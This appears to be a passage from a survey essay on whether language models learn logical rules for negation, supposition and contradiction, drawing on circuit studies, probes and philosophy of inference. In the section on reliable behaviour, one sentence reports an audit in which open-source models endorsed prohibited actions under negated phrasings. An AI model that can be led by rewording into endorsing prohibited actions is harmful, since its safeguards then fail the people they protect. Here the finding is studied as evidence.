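*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a network learns a known, correct reasoning procedure through training, whereas the circuit studies examine how an already trained network reasons. Its problems, called SimpleLogic, give facts such as "Alice is smart" and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and the network must decide whether a further claim about Alice can be proved. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't matter. Each rule has one to three conditions, the problems contain no "or" or "not", and proofs take up to six steps.

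A procedure called forward chaining solves all such problems. It starts with the given facts, applies every rule whose conditions are already established, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. If Alice is smart and one rule is "If smart, evil", the first round adds that Alice is evil. The circuit in Gemma starts from the question instead.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT network with *n* layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that needs up to *n* − 2 steps. They chose the network's weights themselves. The first layer converts the text into a suitable format, each later layer performs one round of forward chaining, and the last also checks whether the claim is among those proved. They built a 12-layer version, the size of BERT-base, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

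They then trained an ordinary BERT-base on 560,000 problems generated in one of two ways. The first method picks facts and rules at random, then works out what can be proved. The second picks at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules consistent with that. Either method can generate any SimpleLogic problem, so a model that had learned to reason should do well on both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

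| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

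When trained on both kinds of problem, the model did well on new problems from the same mixture, but its accuracy fell again when the researchers slightly changed the second method so that claims tended to have more alternative proofs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features of the problems. For example, adding a rule can make more claims provable but can never make a provable claim unprovable. Problems with many rules therefore tend to have the answer "true", and in the rules-first data most problems with more than 40 rules do. This tendency follows from logic itself, so even carefully made datasets will usually contain it. A model can then use the number of rules to guess the answer without applying any of them. The researchers could balance the data for the number of rules, but they argue that there are countless such features and that removing them all together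 is computationally infeasible.

However, the model trained on rules-first problems was still 99.3 per cent accurate on two-step problems of the other kind. It may have learned a correct procedure for short proofs and relied on statistics for longer ones, or it may have learned features that happen to work for short proofs in both kinds of problem. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but examining the trained network's internals might.

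A later paper, *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), gives a more powerful existence proof. It constructs a transformer that can check whether any logical formula up to a chosen size can be true, by following a standard algorithm that tries out values and backtracks when they fail. Like the hand-built BERT, this shows what weights can encode but leaves open whether training would produce such weights.

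Zhang and colleagues' result applies most directly to the small transformer in *A Implies B*, which got a perfect score on puzzles built the same way as its training data. Its signal for which chain the question concerns has only two settings, because every puzzle contains exactly two chains. The network clearly uses this signal to get its answers, but the signal could lack a suitable setting for a puzzle with three chains. Gemma and Mistral were not trained on these puzzles and were only given solved examples in the prompt, so they are less likely to depend on features specific to the template. But the evidence for their circuits comes from puzzles with two rules and five letters, and a longer or differently constructed puzzle might require other heads.

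## The mechanisms compared with the rules of proof

The table compares the main experiments. Its last column gives the highest of the four grades (stored pairs, local operation, truth function, inference rule) for which each experiment provides positive evidence.

| Finding | Method | Range of content | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth directions shared by affirmative and negated statements (Bürger and colleagues) | Reading | Simple facts on six topics | Truth function, if the model uses the directions |
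| Truth readable from statements with "and" and "or" (Bao and colleagues) | Reading | The same six topics | None, since counting the true halves would be enough |
| "Not gas" leads to "solid" (Zhou and colleagues) | Intervention, plus word lists | 162 questions with an explicit negation word | Local operation |
| Negated questions lead to a favoured alternative (Yoon and colleagues) | Intervention | Six collections of questions | Local operation |
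| Heads that affect negated sentences in GPT-2 Small (Al Mofael and colleagues) | Intervention | Eight sentence templates | None established |
| A variable for "not" in BERT (Geiger and colleagues) | Intervention | Sentence pairs that differ in one noun | Truth function, for one trained task |
| Polarities of a statement and a claim (Doan and colleagues) | Intervention | Reports of single events | Truth function, over a narrow range |
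| Choosing a premise (*A Implies B*) | Intervention | Puzzles with two rules and five letters | Part of an inference rule |
| Completing syllogisms (Kim and colleagues) | Intervention | Arguments with three terms | Local operation |

No experiment fully reaches the highest grade. Doan and colleagues' result is the best evidence for a truth function, because it comes from interventions on models not trained for the task, but it covers only one kind of sentence. The truth directions cover many subjects, but the evidence for them comes only from probes.

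### Supposition

To use negation introduction internally, a network would have to record which claims are only supposed and stop relying on them once the supposition ends. No published experiment appears to have looked for such a record in a language model.

The available evidence concerns proofs that models write out. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on short proofs about invented creatures, such as "sterpuses". The prompts contained solved examples, and a script compared each step the model wrote with a correct proof. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct proofs.

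| Rule | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and elimination for "and" | over 95 (all models) | over 95 (all models) |
| Elimination for "if" | 68 (SmolLM2, 135 million parameters) | 78 (OpenELM Instruct, 270 million) |
| Elimination for "or" (proof by cases) | 0 (GPT-2 Large, 762 million) | 53 (OpenELM Instruct, 1.1 billion) |
| Proof by contradiction | 0 (GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion) | 22 (StableLM 2 Zephyr, 1.6 billion) |

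The two hardest rules are the ones that require a supposition. Hsiao and Dutta attribute the difficulty to the length of the proofs, which would also explain the pattern. They also conclude that proof by contradiction requires about 1.6 billion parameters, but their figures cast doubt on this. The 270-million-parameter OpenELM Instruct got 11 per cent of these proofs right before any further training. The zeros in the table come from GPT-2 models, which saw three solved examples instead of eight because they can't take longer prompts. Training on more examples raised one small model's score from 3 to 46 per cent and lowered another's from 3 to 0.

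*Large Language Models as an Indirect Reasoner* (2024) puts the procedure in the prompt, instructing the model to assume the negation of a conclusion, look for a contradiction, and reject the assumption if it finds one. The supposition is then part of the text, where attention can retrieve it like any other sentence. This makes the internal task easier but doesn't remove it. In the proof about the lamp, "the switch is on" is still in the text after line 6, so something has to prevent the model from relying on it.

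An experimenter could start with a simpler case by comparing "Suppose the switch is on. Then the lamp is lit" with "The switch is on, so the lamp is lit". Both versions allow the same next steps until the text sets the supposition aside. After that, only the assertion supports "the lamp is lit". If a network keeps track of suppositions, patching the relevant state from one version into the other should change its answers only after that point.

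Such a result would also be relevant to negation. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) defines ¬A as "if A, then False", which makes the introduction and elimination rules for negation special cases of the corresponding rules for "if". But the circuit studies of "if" and Hsiao and Dutta's tests cover only elimination.

### Contradiction

Negation elimination derives an absurdity, ⊥, from A and ¬A. On a truth table, "A and not A" is false, like "Paris is in Japan". In a proof, however, reaching a contradiction from a supposition refutes it whatever the reasoner knows about the world, whereas reaching "Paris is in Japan" refutes it only for someone who already accepts that Paris is not in Japan. A network with this rule should therefore respond to contradictions in a way that it doesn't respond to ordinary falsehoods.

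The closest study of this is Lee's *When Language Describes the Impossible* (2026), which had Gemma 3 4B classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. One contradiction described an object as entirely red and not red at the same time and in the same respect. Its coherent counterpart described an object that is red on one side and not red on the other. Lee trained a linear probe on the activation just before the model's answer. On cases left out of training, the probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18 (chance is 0.5). Classifiers that used only the statements' words or length scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so the probe was probably not just detecting vocabulary.

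This is some evidence of an internal trace of incoherence, but not of a state like ⊥. The probe grouped contradictions with paradoxes and philosophical puzzles, and the model labelled 12 of the 24 contradictions as paradoxes. The four categories don't include ordinary falsehoods, so the experiment can't distinguish impossibility from falsehood. Lee also points out that every coherent statement was written as a control, which the probe might have detected, and that the study did not intervene on the model.

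*Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) examines conflicts between a text and what a model already knows, using 1,146 questions that Mistral-7B answers correctly. Classifiers trained on the model's activations were 91 or 95 per cent accurate, depending on the method, at distinguishing passages that contradict its answers from passages that agree with them. But because the model's answers were correct, the contradicting passages were also false, so a truth direction could have separated the two kinds of passage without the model comparing a claim with its denial.

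*How Does LLM Process Conflicting Information* (2025) used activation patching on premises that conflict with stored knowledge. Both attention and MLP layers contributed, and the effects were stronger when the conflicting information came first. Negation elimination gives the same result whichever of A and ¬A comes first, so this order effect fits competition between sources of information better than the rule. *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues) links contradiction to how improbable a model rates a sentence's words. Surprisal measures the model's outputs, though, and could also be high for an irrelevant sentence.

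The mechanism for negated questions seems to work against negation elimination, which requires A and ¬A to be available together. Gemma retrieves "Madrid" less strongly when the question contains "not", and a network that handles "not" by weakening A is less likely to have both available. Yoon and colleagues contrast this mechanism with research suggesting that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude.

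### Double negation

In classical logic, ¬¬A is equivalent to A. For a model to follow this rule, only the part of the activation that carries the truth value has to return to its original state after two negations. We shouldn't expect the rest to match, because the model also needs to keep track of the wording to continue the text. *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) reached a stricter conclusion about an older design, in which each word has both a vector and a matrix. Under the paper's requirements for negation, such a model could not make a double negation return to the original representation.

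No published study of model internals appears to check whether a second "not" reverses the effect of the first. A simple test would be to train a truth probe on affirmative and singly negated statements, then apply it to statements such as "It is not the case that Paris is not in France". If the second "not" does reverse the first, the AUROC should be close to 1. If the network represents only whether the sentence contains a "not", the AUROC should be close to 0, because the probe would classify every double negation as if it were a single one.

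Existing results don't settle which to expect. In Zhou and colleagues' plots, adding "not" moved activations in roughly the same direction whatever the phrase. If a second "not" added the same shift, the activation would move further from the plain phrase's, and later layers would have to treat two shifts differently from one. In Doan and colleagues' experiment, two negations did cancel, but one was in the statement and the other in the claim.

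The antonym heads that *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes could imitate double negation. If a head maps "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", applying it twice returns the original word. This works only where opposites come in pairs. A network that replaced "not gas" with "solid" would lose the information that the thing might be liquid, and a second "not" could not recover it.

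Evidence from model outputs is mixed. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests whether models track when a pronoun can refer back to something in an earlier sentence. "It is red" can follow "Ann owns a car" but not "Ann doesn't own a car", while a double negation makes the reference possible again. All the models gave the continuation a higher probability after the affirmative sentence than after the negated one. Three had difficulty ranking the double negation above the single one, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B ranked them in the reverse order. Adding "in fact" to the continuation made it most probable after the double negation, but also made it more probable after the single negation than after the affirmative sentence in every model. The phrase may simply be common after double negations.

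### Modus ponens, conjunction and proof by cases

The best internal evidence is for the elimination rule for "if" (modus ponens). The circuit in *A Implies B* finds the relevant rule and a fact that satisfies it, but the experiments stop before the model draws the conclusion. Hsiao and Dutta looked at that last step in a single problem, with the premises "Sterpuses are transparent" and "Wren is a sterpus." Gemma 2 9B correctly concluded that Wren is transparent, while the smallest GPT-2 repeated that Wren is a sterpus. In 13 of the Gemma heads they inspected, "transparent" received more attention than any other token except the first. This doesn't show that the heads draw the conclusion, because a head that copies a word into the answer would attend to it whether or not it followed from the premises. Hsiao and Dutta did not intervene on any head.

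For "and", the models' near-perfect scores are weak evidence that they apply a rule. A model can infer "A" from "A and B" just by copying part of the sentence, and can infer "A and B" from "A" and "B" just by joining the two sentences. A harder test would put the "and" inside a conditional, where its elimination rule doesn't apply. None of the interventions in the table tests this.

The puzzles in *A Implies B* come close to the introduction rule for "or", since the model has to recognise that F alone satisfies "F or G". Proof by cases is much more demanding because it requires two separate suppositions. There seems to be no study of how models carry it out internally, so the evidence consists of written proofs like those in Hsiao and Dutta's tests.

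### Truth values and steps in a proof

Most of the evidence that models treat "not" in a general way comes from truth directions. A truth direction classifies each sentence separately as true or false, while a rule of proof relates premises to a conclusion. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" are both true, but neither follows from the other, and a probe that classifies both correctly doesn't show whether one follows from the other. "Wren is transparent" follows from its premises even though nobody knows whether it is true, because Wren doesn't exist. Truth directions therefore fit a truth function better than a proof rule.

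The mechanisms may also depend on factual knowledge, unlike rules of proof. A reasoner can apply modus ponens to a claim without knowing anything about its subject. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) reports that the number of dimensions truth occupies in small language models varies with what the model knows.

One study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), does connect truth directions with inference. It shifted a premise's activation along a truth direction and checked whether a sentence that the premise entails or contradicts also moved. The results suggest that truth directions play a causal part in inferences from the surrounding text. A truth function applied to each sentence separately would not produce this effect, so the study is the strongest challenge to the argument. But the probe's output also often changed in response to contexts that should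 have made no difference to a sentence's truth.

Comparing shifts towards "true" and towards "false" could help distinguish a rule from a looser link between truth values. Given "if the switch is on, the lamp is lit", establishing that the switch is on supports "the lamp is lit". Establishing that it is off doesn't settle whether the lamp is lit, since something else might light it. If moving "the switch is on" towards "false" moved "the lamp is lit" just as far towards "false", the network would be treating the two sentences as true or false together, which modus ponens does not justify.

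Probes also cannot show the order of a computation. Kretschmar, commenting on a forum post about Bürger and colleagues' work, describes the polarity-sensitive direction as the exclusive-or of whether a sentence is true and whether it is negated. This agrees with the earlier reading of that direction as the truth of the core claim, because the claim's truth, the presence of "not" and the sentence's truth are each the exclusive-or of the other two. The same pattern of activations could therefore come from a network that computes the sentence's truth from the claim's truth or from one that does the reverse.

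A good defence of the truth-function view is that the classical rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if" prove exactly the conclusions that truth tables validate, so a system that computed the tables could support every one of these inferences. In the lamp example, checking the truth table leads to the same conclusion without a proof.

Checking whether an argument is valid requires more than a truth value for each sentence. The system has to confirm that no row of the truth table makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The value a probe finds for "Paris is in France" belongs to only one row, the one the model represents as actual. The number of rows doubles with each added claim, so twenty claims give more than a million. Working through a row means supposing that each claim has the value listed there. A truth function can therefore support the inferences only if the network can also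 apply it to values that differ from the ones it represents as actual.

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* shows by construction that transformers can, in principle, reason from assumed truth values. In trained models, experimenters can impose such values through interchange interventions. When the answer then changes as the truth table predicts, the network has in effect evaluated another row. No one has tested whether the words "suppose that Paris is in Japan" would set the same internal state without an intervention.

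### Whether a rule needs a matching structure

Even complete answers to these experimental questions might not settle whether a network has a rule for "not", because philosophers disagree about what having a rule involves. On one view, the system's inner structure must mirror the rule. The best argument for this is that structure explains how a single ability can cover new sentences, which is why Evans and Davies looked for a common cause behind a speaker's responses. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) offers a version of this view for language models, treating a logical operator as a distinctive operation on whatever is in its scope. For "not", the operation turns continuations that suit A into continuations that suit ¬A.

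The strongest evidence for this view would be a component that performs the same operation on unrelated claims, on its own output, and on claims that the text only supposes. Separate mechanisms for different subjects would be evidence against a general rule, as would the stock alternatives that Yoon and colleagues found. People who hold this view also have to specify how closely a mechanism must match the rules of proof. If they required it to match every line of a natural deduction proof, a person who reasoned flawlessly with truth tables would not count as following the rules for "not".

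### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

Others would say that reliable dispositions are enough, whatever produces them. We credit people with understanding "not" without examining their brains, and two people who reach valid conclusions by different routes both reason well. On this view, the proof-checking program, the truth-table user and a network with an unfamiliar mechanism have equal standing if they would all respond correctly across the full range of cases.

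That range has to include different wordings and inconsistent information. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed greatly when a negation was expressed with a prefix instead of the word "not", even though the meaning was identical. It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation and 100 per cent under compound negation. Dispositions like these depend too much on wording to amount to a general rule.

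Models differ greatly, though, in how often they detect contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where imaginary places lie and asked them either to infer a relation or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o detected the inconsistency in 15 per cent of 380 cases and Llama 3 8B in 9 per cent, while o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, detected it in 99 per cent. In classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, so a model that simply named a relation had not drawn an invalid conclusion, but it had failed to detect that the premises could not all be true.

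On this view, broader tests of behaviour matter most, and a model could qualify even if an earlier one did not. No test covers every sentence, so internal findings are useful for predicting how a model will handle the rest. Evidence of a general mechanism is a reason to expect correct answers on untested sentences, while evidence of a local mechanism is a reason to expect failures where words have no familiar opposites.

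### Rules as part of a public practice

The philosopher Robert Brandom denies that dispositions are enough for meaning, because they don't distinguish what someone does from what is correct. For example, BERT's answers on negated pairs before further training were highly regular, and would have been almost perfect for a language in which "not" made no difference to entailment. They count as mistakes because English speakers use "not" differently, and nothing in BERT's weights establishes that standard. On Brandom's account, meaning depends on norms that participants in a practice apply to one another by keeping track of what each has committed to and is entitled to assert.

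Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply this account to language models. They start from what Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls material inference. For example, the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" is good without the added premise that all apples are fruit. On this view, formal logic develops later from such practices. The inference from "poodle" to "dog" in the entailment experiments is also material. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models learn material inferences from text, and that logical inference is a by-product of a model's weights rather than something encoded in the model.

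This last contrast is doubtful, because a polarity variable that a network learns in training is both a product of the weights and part of how the model encodes the problem. Arai and Tsugawa point out that nobody programmed logical rules into these models and that the models reason imperfectly, but a model could still learn a structure that matches a rule over some range.

Arai and Tsugawa's account of correctness does not depend on that claim. They suggest that human ratings during training act as sanctions, so that standards of correctness arise between models and people, or between models when one rates another. To answer Brandom's objection to dispositions, they draw on a distinction between participants in a practice, who follow its norms, and an outside observer, who can describe the same conduct as a set of dispositions. It is less clear that a model is a participant, since ratings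 change its behaviour as rewards change an animal's, and they leave open whether models use concepts as Brandom requires of rational beings. They also acknowledge that his theory deals in whole propositions, whereas networks process continuous vectors.

The relevant findings would come mainly from conversations that test whether a model that has asserted both A and ¬A withdraws one when challenged, gives a reason for its choice, and holds the other speaker to the same standard. Studying the model's inner structure might help explain that conduct, but cannot establish whether it is correct. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that attention heads that copy or suppress earlier words may be central to explaining norms without reducing them to dispositions. The syllogism circuit is a reason for caution, because it may suppress repeated terms whether or not the argument is valid.
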